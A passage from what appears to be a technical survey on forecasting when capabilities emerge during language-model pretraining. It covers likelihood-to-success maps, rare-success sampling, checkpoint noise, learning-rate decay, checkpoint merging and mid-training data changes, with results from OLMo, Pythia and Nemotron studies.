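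Bhagia and colleagues' predictions were within about 2 percentage points on four benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, they predicted 48.4 percent and the model scored 49.0. On the other four benchmarks, the error averaged 6.9 points. It was largest on ARC-Challenge, where they predicted 51.5 percent for the same model and it scored 61.9. In a safety setting, an underestimate like this would mean a late alarm. The map from loss to score caused part of the error. Even with the target models' true loss as input, its prediction for ARC-Challenge was too low by 5 to 8 percent of the actual score, because the small models' results had not shown how steep the curve would become.

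A developer with a run under way could use small models to map likelihood to task success, and use the run's own likelihood curve to forecast likelihood. But the small models must already have some success at the task. Bhagia and colleagues had the models score the full text of each option, because only models with several billion weights can answer with the right letter. If no small model can do a dangerous task, the developer can't fit the map from their results any more than from the unfinished run's.

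Later work questioned whether predicting accuracy in two steps helps. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without predicting likelihood first. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for fitting, the direct method had an average relative error of 2.0 percent, against 6.4 percent for the two-step method with an S-shaped map. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to mistakes in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy. However, they fitted the direct curve only to runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so the direct method forecasts better only once an ability has started to show, and can't be used before then.

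Using the crossing point itself from a sister run would be riskier. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models that differ only in their seed. The same ability appeared at different points in training, and at the smallest sizes some models never learned a simple repetition task that others did. A sister run that crossed at 3 trillion tokens is therefore weak evidence that this run will cross at the same point.

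### Sampling until rare successes appear

A model that fails all 100 attempts at a question may still have a pass rate slightly above zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024). This method keeps sampling answers to a question until one or two have passed. If the model needs *K* attempts to get *r* passes, the estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*. They set a limit of 10,000 attempts for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 100,000 for other tasks.

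In the worked example, 100,000 attempts at the 400-billion-token checkpoint would have an 81 percent chance of producing at least one success. A success would give the developer a real data point for the map more than 9 trillion tokens before the crossing. At 100 billion tokens, the same number of attempts would almost certainly produce no successes.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and used the six smaller sizes in each, up to 1.5 billion weights, to predict the pass rate of the largest, which had 2.4 billion. Their best-known prediction, for HumanEval in one series, was 5.987 percent, and the model scored 5.990 percent. Their other three predictions were further off, too high by 2, 3 and 19 percent of the true value. The largest model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the second largest.

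Some of the programming problems were so hard that the small models had too few successes for a fit. For these, Hu and colleagues took a likelihood-to-success map from the easier problems:

$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = 0.22 \times (\text{total loss on the reference solution})$$

If the reference solution were the only program that passed, the factor would be 1. It is much lower because many other programs also pass. A reference solution with a loss of 20 nats has a probability of about two in a billion, but the map gives a pass rate of 1.2 percent. On a set of questions about dates, where there is usually one right answer in one format, the factor was 0.96, so a developer can't use the factor from one kind of task for another. Even within HumanEval, individual problems were scattered widely around the line. The method also assumes that hard problems follow the same line as easy ones, which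 is the assumption a forecaster of dangerous abilities would most like to check.

Heavy sampling also requires a task with an automatic test and a chance of guessing correctly that is close to zero, which rules out multiple choice. For a task of identifying films from emojis, Hu and colleagues had to remove titles that are common words, such as "It", because small models produced them by luck. On three of eight tasks with unusual patterns, the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, pass rates grew faster with model size than the usual formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have placed the crossing point too late.

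*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates success over very many attempts from a limited number of samples. This could reduce the sampling needed to study rare successes, but if an agent needs hours for each attempt at a task, even a few thousand attempts per checkpoint may be too many.

### Fine-tuning to bring success forward

Snell and colleagues used further training instead. They observed that when they fine-tuned a weak model on examples of a task, it began to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than an untuned model would, and that more examples moved this point further forward. They measured the stage of pretraining by the model's general prediction error *L*, not by answer likelihood, and described accuracy as a flat line with a bend:

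$$\text{accuracy} = b + s \cdot \max(T(n) - L,\ 0)$$

Accuracy stays at the base *b* until the prediction error falls below *T*(*n*), and then rises with slope *s*. The threshold *T*(*n*) depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *n*. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to *T*(*n*), and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the prediction error at which the model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

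They used checkpoints from a single run of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion weights, and four benchmarks on which it performed at or near chance. They then compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions, which did learn the tasks. With all the 3-billion-weight checkpoints, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true bend on every benchmark. Without the later checkpoints, they could still predict the bend on MMLU and on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On the other two benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half that compute.

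A factor of four in compute would be a useful lead time. If a run's compute grows in proportion to its tokens, the warning for a crossing at 10 trillion tokens would come at 2.5 trillion. But the 3-billion run never reached a clear crossing, so it doesn't yet test forecasting within a run. The margin of 0.1 nats may also be generous. For a hard programming benchmark, the same team placed the bend about 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, and estimated that reaching it would take a model with about 325 billion. Nobody could check that forecast, but it suggests that a tenth of a nat can correspond to a large difference in scale.

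The method is awkward to use for dangerous abilities because the developer needs training examples of the dangerous task and has to create models that are better at it. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to be less effective for agents, which must combine many skills.

Developers have since used brief fine-tuning to monitor runs, without the forecasting step. *ZGCM-1* (2026) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a mathematics and search model on the same examples and then tested each one. The score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 36 percent at the end of general pretraining to 74 percent at the end of mid-training, although the last checkpoint got three passes through the fine-tuning data and the others got two. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests nine pretraining checkpoints of a 30-billion-weight model on real software tasks before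 any post-training, and breaks performance down into separate behaviours. If a checkpoint can already do parts of a task, a developer could fit a map for those parts before any checkpoint can do the whole task.

### How stable is the link between likelihood and pass rate?

All of these approaches are more useful if the fitted map stays the same as models improve. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The study tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, the harder competition benchmark. It used eight checkpoints of each size, leaving out some checkpoints that other researchers had identified as abnormal. Each checkpoint attempted every problem at least 16,000 times, so the team could measure pass rates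 far below what an ordinary test would detect.

Both benchmarks come with worked reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the probability of these solutions over the problems, and call the result GoldProb. Their equation links it to pass-at-*k*:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = \xi_0(k) + K_0(k) \cdot \left[ -\ln(\text{GoldProb}) \right]^{\kappa(k)}$$

The three fitted numbers depend on *k*, the number of attempts the model gets. *ξ*₀ is a floor that limits the pass rate even when the model gives the reference solution probability 1, *K*₀ is a scale factor, and *κ* sets how steeply the pass rate responds to likelihood. As *k* grows, the floor falls towards zero and *κ* rises.

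The team compared this likelihood equation with two others, one that predicts pass-at-*k* from training compute and one that uses model size and tokens separately. They fitted each equation to low-compute checkpoints, predicted the finished 12-billion-parameter model's results, and then repeated this with higher-compute checkpoints. On GSM8K, the parameters of the two other equations settled down only when the fit included checkpoints within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The likelihood equation's parameters were already close to their final values when the highest-compute checkpoint in the fit had about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Very weak models and much stronger ones therefore lay on nearly the same curve, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a curve fitted to other models.

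But the stable parameters did not lead to better predictions. All three equations had similar errors, with the likelihood equation slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many. For the compute equation, the error in −ln(pass@*k*) levelled off at about 10 percent for 1 and 100 attempts. An error of that size in the map would turn a true pass rate of 5 percent into a prediction between 3.7 and 6.7 percent. In the worked example, it would put the forecast crossing between about 8 and 14 trillion tokens, even if the developer knew the likelihood curve perfectly.

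The stability also depended on the benchmark. On MATH, *κ* was stable across only about two orders of magnitude, while the corresponding exponent in the compute equation was stable across three. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why. Since dangerous tasks are likely to be hard for the model until late in the run, the MATH result may be the better guide to them.

The compute equation also shows that a fitted floor can be misleading. Its floor for a single attempt at GSM8K was about 2 nats, which would mean no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above 14 percent. Later models do far better. The floor describes the Pythia models and their data, and a developer who took it as a limit on the ability itself would have dismissed a real warning.

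One weakness of GoldProb as a warning measure is that the easiest problems dominate it, because it averages probabilities. If one reference solution has a probability of one in a hundred and another of one in a trillion, the second could become a million times more likely without visibly changing the average. It is also unclear why the probability of one particular solution should track the pass rate so closely when a problem has a huge number of valid solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this question and ask whether the relationship would hold if developers optimized for GoldProb.

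The main limitation for a developer in the middle of a run is that this test differs from the forecast they need to make. The equation's input is the reference likelihood of the model it predicts. Researchers can measure that on a finished model, but the developer would have to extrapolate it, which brings back the problem of the floor. The study also pools checkpoints from models of different sizes. The largest Pythia model has almost 900 times as many weights as the smallest, so nearly three of the five orders of magnitude come from model size rather than progress within a run. The result supports applying a map fitted to smaller models to a larger one on tasks like GSM8K, but it doesn't show whether a map fitted to the first third of a single run would hold for the rest.

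## How much of the movement between checkpoints is noise?

A developer who fits a curve to part of a run has to judge which rises and dips in the scores reflect real changes in the model, because scores move between neighbouring checkpoints even when the model has barely changed. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights. A real gain of half a point would be hard to see in such a curve.

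### Why do neighbouring checkpoints score differently?

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) traces the movement to two sources. The first is training. Each update depends on which batch of text comes next, so the weights fluctuate around their longer-term path, and a checkpoint saves them at an arbitrary point. The second is the test. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a single attempt has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *N* attempts divides that variance by *N* but doesn't reduce the fluctuation in the weights. HumanEval has only 164 problems. If a model had a 12 percent chance of solving each one, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 2.5 points with one attempt per problem, or 0.6 points with sixteen.

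Answer likelihood has no sampling noise, because the same checkpoint gives the same number each time. It still changes during training, but a small change in the weights changes it only slightly. A test that scores only the model's top choice can exaggerate the movement, because a tiny change in the weights can flip a near-tie between two answers.

On a yes-no test, a slight shift in a model's preference towards "yes" can flip many answers at once. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-no reading questions, while developing OLMo 3 because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one. Adding questions can't average out an error they all share. Heineman and colleagues found that most benchmarks improved with size up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. Their largest benchmark, a machine-written set of about 30,000 questions,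 was noisier between checkpoints than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a set of easy science questions.

Noise does the most damage when a developer fits a slope to a few points. If *n* equally spaced checkpoints have independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the standard error of the fitted slope, per checkpoint, is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2 - 1)}}$$

Suppose the pass rate is rising by 0.2 points per checkpoint, the noise is 0.5 points, and the crossing point is 4 points away. The true wait is then 20 checkpoints. A slope estimated from five checkpoints has a standard error of 0.16, so estimates within one standard error of the true slope predict waits of between 11 and 95 checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the range narrows to between 18 and 22.

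### Signal, noise and their ratio

Heineman and colleagues measured noise across 465 models and 30 benchmarks. They wanted to know which benchmarks developers can trust when they use small models to make decisions about large ones, and their definitions reflect that purpose. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's last *n* checkpoint scores, divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{m}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - \bar{m})^2}$$

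Signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of different models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |s_j - s_k|}{\bar{s}}$$

A developer would first check the signal-to-noise ratio before trusting a comparison. A ratio of 10 means that the gap between the best and worst models is roughly ten times the typical distance between one model's scores and their average. In one comparison, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but CommonsenseQA's noise was 0.010 and MMLU's was 0.004, so MMLU's ratio was more than twice as high.

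On benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, small models were better at predicting which of two training datasets would produce the better large model, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Noise alone had a correlation of 0.65 with the error in forecasting a 13-billion-weight model's score from smaller models, which leaves more than half of the variation in that error unexplained.

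The signal in this ratio comes from differences between models, so it doesn't measure progress within a run. A developer extending a single run should compare the noise with the improvement expected over the period. For example, if bits per byte falls by 0.02 over 100 billion tokens and its standard deviation between checkpoints is 0.005, the improvement is four times the noise. The same benchmark could have a much higher or lower ratio across models.

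### Can one run reveal how much chance matters?

Repeating a large run to measure the effect of chance is too expensive, so Heineman and colleagues tested whether the noise in the final checkpoints of a single run could serve as a substitute. They used their 20 extra 1-billion-weight runs, which varied in starting weights or data order. For each benchmark, they averaged the scores at the end of each run, measured how widely these averages differed between runs, and compared that spread with the single-run noise.

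Benchmarks with noisier scores across a run's final checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs with different starting weights or data orders. Noise in the final checkpoints accounted for 82 percent of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores varied with starting weights, and 86 percent for data order. It accounted for 95 percent of the differences in checkpoint-to-checkpoint movement over a whole run. A developer with one run can therefore tell which benchmark scores depend heavily on chance. These figures are correlations, so they don't show that the different kinds of noise are equally large. They also describe scores at the end of training, not when each run acquires an ability.

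In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured the spread directly in larger models. They trained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their starting weights, and tested each at 21 checkpoints. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and 1.1 points on HumanEval. The spread stayed fairly constant as scores rose on the three benchmarks they plotted, which gives some support to applying a noise estimate from early in a run to later checkpoints.

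The usual margin of error for a test score, about 4 points either way on HumanEval, allows for the chance that different questions would have been easier or harder. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so much of that uncertainty cancels out of a trend, and the usual margin would be the wrong measure of noise between checkpoints.

Estimating noise also takes more checkpoints than a developer might expect. Heineman and colleagues drew subsets from 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. On most benchmarks, the noise estimate from five checkpoints came within 20 percent of the estimate from all 30 less than half the time, while the estimate from 20 checkpoints did so about 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure is too high because each subset of 20 makes up two thirds of the full set it is compared with. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, an estimate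 from 20 checkpoints would come within 20 percent of the true noise level closer to 80 percent of the time.

### How much steadier is bits per byte?

Replacing pass-fail scores with bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio on most of the 30 benchmarks, with the largest gains on difficult tasks that require written answers. The table shows the ratios for models with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. It also shows the forecast errors from using models of up to that size to predict the results of a model with 13 billion weights.

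| Benchmark | Ratio, pass-fail | Ratio, bits per byte | Forecast error, pass-fail | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% |

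On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst models' pass-fail scores was barely larger than the ordinary variation in one model's scores. Pass-fail scores become more informative once models can do the task. On Minerva MATH, the ratio of the gap to the variation was 2.3 at 1.5 billion weights and 10.2 at 32 billion, in a comparison that used other groups of models. Bits per byte therefore has its largest advantage over pass-fail scores while the model still fails the task.

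*Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, tested in Portuguese. Scores on several tests with free-form answers were extremely volatile, and some improved clearly only after more than 700 billion tokens of training. Scores on tests that compared the likelihoods of possible completions were much steadier. The paper's ratio is the mean score divided by the standard deviation, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table. If the standard deviation covers the whole run, it also counts real progress as noise.

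Each forecast error in the table applies only to the measure being predicted, either bits per byte or pass-fail scores. A developer who predicts future bits per byte on MBPP with an error of only 1 percent may still predict the pass rate less accurately, because the likelihood-to-success map adds error.

Bits per byte had a lower forecast error on 73 percent of benchmarks. The error grew most on SQuAD and Jeopardy, and it also grew on AutoBencher (the large machine-written set), CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, PIQA and BoolQ. Part of the problem on SQuAD is that the true value is close to zero, so even a small miss is a large relative error. In another fit from the same study, the miss was about 0.05 bits per byte on a true value of about 0.15. For a 10-byte answer, a miss of that size changes the likelihood by a factor of 1.4.

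Luck may explain some of the other exceptions. On AutoBencher, the pass-fail forecast was only 0.2 percent off, even though the 13-billion-weight model's score varied by 1.3 percent between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues argue that it takes luck for a forecast's error to be smaller than the noise in the score it predicts. Luck can't explain the results on SQuAD and Jeopardy, where the pass-fail errors were well above the noise.

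### What does averaging cost?

The simplest way to reduce noise is to average the scores of several recent checkpoints. If the noise in each score is independent, averaging five scores reduces its standard deviation by a factor of about 2.2. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the final five scores of each small model, their forecasts for the larger model improved on 20 of 30 benchmarks. The error in forecasting the pass-fail score fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points on GSM8K but rose from 7.7 to 8.9 on HumanEval. Averaging barely changed the GSM8K forecast in bits per byte, which had much less noise to remove. Wang and colleagues also average the checkpoints' weights, which produces a different model to test.

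Averaging delays the alarm during a run. In the invented example below, the true pass rate rises by one percentage point per checkpoint, and the alarm sounds at 5 percent.

| Checkpoint | True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Average of last five measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.3% | |
| 2 | 2% | 1.6% | |
| 3 | 3% | 3.2% | |
| 4 | 4% | 5.1% | |
| 5 | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 6% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
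| 7 | 7% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 8% | 7.8% | 6.1% |

The raw score triggers the alarm at checkpoint 4, one checkpoint too early, and then drops back below the line. The average triggers it at checkpoint 7, two checkpoints late, when the true rate is already 7 percent. On a steady trend, an average of the last *k* scores lags by (*k* − 1)/2 checkpoints. If the checkpoints are 100 billion tokens apart, the two-checkpoint delay is 200 billion tokens, or about a day and a half at the speed of the larger OLMo 3 run. The average also understates the pass rate most when the ability is improving fastest.

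Fitting a straight line to the same five scores removes the delay as long as the trend is straight, but it removes less of the noise than averaging does. The line's value at the latest checkpoint has a standard error of 77 percent of the noise in a single score, compared with 45 percent for the average. It is generally better to fit a curve to the raw scores than to the averages, because neighbouring averages share most of their data. They lie close to a smooth curve even when all of them are wrong, and a fit that treats them as independent will produce too narrow an interval.

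Saving and testing checkpoints more often would shorten the delay, but checkpoints that are very close together may share the same jitter. A better test can reduce noise without any delay. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose different questions for each checkpoint, depending on how capable it is. They model the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

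where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. For a given *a*, a question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right, so the test moves to harder questions as the model improves.

To measure the noise, Hofmann and colleagues added up all the movements between neighbouring checkpoints and compared the total with the net change over the run. With 50 random questions, the total was about 19 times the net change, averaged over six models and six benchmarks. With 50 questions matched to the model, it was 6.5 times the net change, less than with 500 random questions.

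The method is hard to apply to a new dangerous capability. Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the results of 102 existing models. Questions that none of those models can answer all get essentially the same estimate, so the method can't rank them by difficulty.

### When is a smooth curve a poor guide?

Averaging and better tests reduce scatter, but they don't correct a forecast that is wrong for some other reason. If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, cleaner data will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. On SQuAD and Jeopardy, bits per byte had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the pass-fail score but a larger forecast error.

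A likelihood measure can also vary little between runs and still improve inconsistently during training. In Madaan and colleagues' ten runs, the ratio of mean to standard deviation across seeds on GSM8K was about twice as high for the likelihood measure as for the pass-fail score. But the later of any two checkpoints from the same run had the better pass-fail score about 87 percent of the time, and the better likelihood only about 65 percent of the time.

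The same study's MMLU results show that a developer who extrapolates from a steady curve could miss a later jump. After 210 billion tokens, the 7-billion-weight models were still close to chance at choosing the correct letter. The probability they gave the correct answer was extremely consistent across seeds, largely because they hadn't yet learned to do the task in this format. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model for longer, its accuracy and the probability it gave the correct answer stayed flat until about 800 billion tokens, when both jumped.

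Progress was visible much earlier when the 7-billion-weight models scored the full text of each answer instead of its letter. Their accuracy by that measure was already 37 percent and had risen steadily during training. Which form of the answer a developer tracks can therefore matter more than the noise left in the curve.

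## What happens to the forecast when the learning rate or the training data change?

In the worked example, the loss follows one smooth curve for the whole run. In practice, developers lower the learning rate, switch to better data late in pretraining, and then post-train the model. Any of these changes can raise the pass rate faster than the earlier checkpoints suggest, so a developer who extends the earlier curve may get the alarm late or not at all.

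### Why does a mid-run checkpoint understate the model?

While the learning rate is high, the weights keep overshooting the values that would give the lowest loss. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, a study from ByteDance, describe this with a standard approximation. If *θ*\* is the best nearby setting of the weights and *δ* is the checkpoint's displacement from it, then

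$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^{*}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta$$

where *H* describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The second term is a penalty for being off the best setting, and it hides part of what the model has learned. When the learning rate falls, the steps get smaller, the weights settle and the penalty shrinks. Scores can then rise quickly even though the model has read little new text.

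The timing of this gain depends on the learning rate schedule. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over almost the whole run. The main alternative holds it constant and lowers it only near the end. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 25-trillion-token run in which NVIDIA lowered the rate over the last fifth. The table shows the learning rate as a share of its peak, ignoring the short warm-up.

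| Share of the run completed | Cosine schedule | Constant, then a drop over the last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 15% | 100% |
| 90% | 2% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% | 1% |

With a cosine learning-rate schedule, a developer who fits a curve to the first quarter of the run has seen very little of the decay. Later checkpoints improve partly because the model has trained on more data and partly because the learning rate is lower, and the fit can't separate the two effects. The schedule also depends on the planned length of the run, so the halfway checkpoint of a 6-trillion-token run is not equivalent to a finished 3-trillion-token run. The planned length can also change. Ettinger and colleagues set a cosine schedule over 5 trillion tokens for the smaller OLMo 3 model, then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion.

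Checkpoints are easier to compare when the learning rate is constant, so the fit is cleaner. But the fitted curve predicts what the model would do if the learning rate never fell, and almost all of the gain from lowering it comes at the end of the run, when there is least time to react.

In the earlier worked example, the pass rate reaches 5 percent at 10 trillion tokens. Suppose the run will stop at 8 trillion, and the final learning-rate decay will lower the loss on the reference answer by 10 percent. The extended curve predicts a final pass rate of 3.9 percent, so the developer expects the model to stay below 5 percent, but the finished model passes 5.4 percent of the time. If the developer could have tested a decayed version of each checkpoint, they would have seen the pass rate reach 5 percent at about 7.4 trillion tokens.

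### Branching off a short decay run

The direct way to get a decayed version is to copy a checkpoint, train the copy as its learning rate falls to zero, and test the result. The main run continues from the original checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues describe doing this at regular intervals as feasible for their 7-billion-weight model but too expensive for their 32-billion-weight model.

The amount of extra training depends on the number and length of the branches. In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) branched 100-billion-token decay runs from a single long run at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, which adds about 5 percent to the training. NVIDIA estimates that a run like its own would need roughly 4 trillion extra tokens, or 16 percent of pretraining, because it assumes four longer branches of 0.5 to 1.5 trillion tokens each.

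Branching also uses up lead time. At the speed of the larger OLMo 3 run, a 100-billion-token branch would occupy the full cluster for about 17 hours. The developer can either pause the main run for that long or train the branch on other processors while the main run continues.

### Merging checkpoints instead

Checkpoint merging imitates the decay without any extra training. The developer takes several recent checkpoints from the same run, averages each weight across them, and tests the averaged model. In the simplest version every checkpoint counts equally:

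$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i$$

Averaging checkpoints that sit on different sides of the best setting partly cancels their displacements. Under the approximation above, averaging *N* checkpoints with unrelated displacements divides the penalty by *N*.

Tian and colleagues show why averaging checkpoints resembles lowering the learning rate. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus the updates made in between, so an equal average of four checkpoints contains all of the first checkpoint, three quarters of the updates between the first and second, half of those between the second and third, and a quarter of those between the third and fourth. Later updates count less, as they do in a linear decay. The developer can imitate other decay curves by weighting the checkpoints unequally. The imitation isn't exact, because smaller steps would have led to different parameter values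 and therefore different updates.

Merging checkpoints can raise scores enough to affect a warning. Li and colleagues merged checkpoints of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. On HumanEval, merging raised the score of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6 and that of a 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6. If the crossing level had been 60 percent, the larger model would have crossed it only after merging.

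Several studies have compared merging checkpoints with actually decaying the learning rate. Li and colleagues split a run at 1.4 trillion tokens, held the learning rate constant in one branch, lowered it in the other, and trained each for 250 billion more tokens. Merged checkpoints from the constant branch were well ahead of the decaying branch at first and about level with it later. Tian and colleagues made the comparison at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, each time merging four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The merged models closely matched the five real decay runs. These are within-run tests on a model with 16 billion weights, so they are fairly direct evidence that merging can show what a short decay would do at a given point in a run.

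NVIDIA tried the method on a much larger model, which has 120 billion weights and uses about 12 billion of them for each token. The team saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens, merged the checkpoints within windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, and kept the best of the three scores. While the learning rate was constant, the best merge scored 2 to 4 points above the raw checkpoint on an average of 12 benchmarks. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the best of three noisy scores tends to be too high. The gap narrowed once the learning rate actually began to decay, and the scores were nearly equal by the end.

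Merging can make the trend easier to read as well. In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues used merged models only for testing and continued training from the raw checkpoints. On four math and programming benchmarks, the later of two checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights scored better about 83 percent of the time with raw checkpoints and 87 percent after merging five at a time. This rose to 90 percent when they also gave the model 16 attempts per problem.

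### Where do merged and decayed models diverge?

A merged score is better treated as an estimate of the model's score after a short decay than as a forecast for the finished model. On a smaller, 30-billion-weight model, NVIDIA found that merging beat a real decay of about 500 billion tokens but gave no improvement over decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion. NVIDIA's actual decay lasted 5 trillion tokens, and a merge made just before it could not include what the model would learn from those tokens.

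For likelihood tracking, the most important difference between merged and decayed models is their loss. Tian and colleagues trained two branches on the same high-quality data for 400 billion tokens. The merged model had a better benchmark average than the decayed one (63.95 against 62.67), but its language-modelling loss was about 3 percent higher (0.697 against 0.675). They interpret this as better generalization. Merging may therefore improve the pass rate while leaving the likelihood worse than a real decay would. If the loss on reference answers were also 3 percent too high, the forecast in the worked example would rise from 10 to about 11 trillion tokens. A likelihood-to-success map fitted to decayed models may also give the wrong pass rate for merged ones.

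Merging widely spaced checkpoints can lower scores early in training, when the weights are still changing quickly. At 204 billion tokens, Li and colleagues got worse scores than the raw checkpoint when they merged checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart. The best spacing also grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for their 7-billion-weight model to about 80 billion for their 100-billion-weight model. They usually merged ten checkpoints, so at the largest size the oldest would be some 720 billion tokens behind the newest. Averaging over that span could dilute an ability present only in the last one or two checkpoints. It would be sensible to test both the raw and the merged checkpoint and base the alarm on the higher score.

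### What does a late change of data do?

Even perfectly simulating the learning rate decay would not capture the effect of new data. Walsh and colleagues chose OLMo 2's mid-training data partly to fix skills that were still weak after pretraining, and they created synthetic problems to improve its math. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it makes forecasting harder, because the tasks with the flattest curves may be the ones the developer is about to target.

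Ettinger and colleagues tested the OLMo models at the end of each stage. In the table, "math" is the average of three benchmarks and "code" is the average of several programming tests. Where the team repeated mid-training, the figures are for the first repeat.

| Model | Mid-training tokens | Math, before and after | Code, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 50 billion | 12.7 → 40.4 | 7.1 → 10.4 | 59.8 → 63.1 |
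| OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | 100 billion | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | 100 billion | 48.4 → 66.8 | 29.8 → 38.4 | 71.7 → 75.9 |

The smaller OLMo 3 model needed 5.9 trillion tokens to reach a math score of 23.5, then gained another 36.3 points from the next 100 billion, about 90 times its average rate of improvement up to then. No reasonable curve through the pretraining scores would have predicted that jump. The model's MMLU score rose by less than 5 points over the same 100 billion tokens, so the forecast error would depend heavily on the task.

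*ArchSpace* (2026) reports similar jumps for two other models on the OLMo 3 test suite, from 27.9 to 46.3 and from 26.2 to 40.5. The scores from before and after mid-training aren't strictly comparable, because the later tests allowed much longer inputs.

Most of OLMo 3's jump in math seems to come from the data rather than the learning rate, which had already dropped to a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining. The best evidence is a pair of trial runs by Ettinger and colleagues, each 100 billion tokens long. One used web pages, questions and answers, and instructions, with no math, code or examples of long reasoning, and the resulting model scored 27.5 in math and 11.9 in code. The other included plenty of math, code and reasoning but no question-answering or instruction data, and its model scored 60.8 and 35.6. A developer who branched off a decay run with data like the first run's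 would have missed most of the coming gain.

Data can also improve skills that a developer isn't watching. In a smaller trial of 5 billion tokens, compared with training on web pages alone, adding synthetic examples of reasoning about math and programs raised the HumanEval score from 7.9 to 19.5 and the score on a set of competition math problems from 6.3 to 13.6. A developer monitoring attack code would therefore need to consider all the data used late in training, including material with no obvious connection to hacking.

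Some of these gains may be narrow. One of the OLMo 3 math datasets consists of 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training questions in the MATH benchmark. The team removed text that matched the benchmarks, but training on such similar problems could still raise the score more than it raises general mathematical ability. The jump would then be a poor guide to how much a dangerous skill would improve from data not designed to teach it.

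Scores can also fall when the training data change. After the stage on long documents, the smaller OLMo 3 model's math score dropped from 59.8 to 54.4, and the larger model's fell from 69.7 to 61.4. A model could cross the danger level during mid-training and drop back below it by the final test, while the stronger checkpoint remained in storage.

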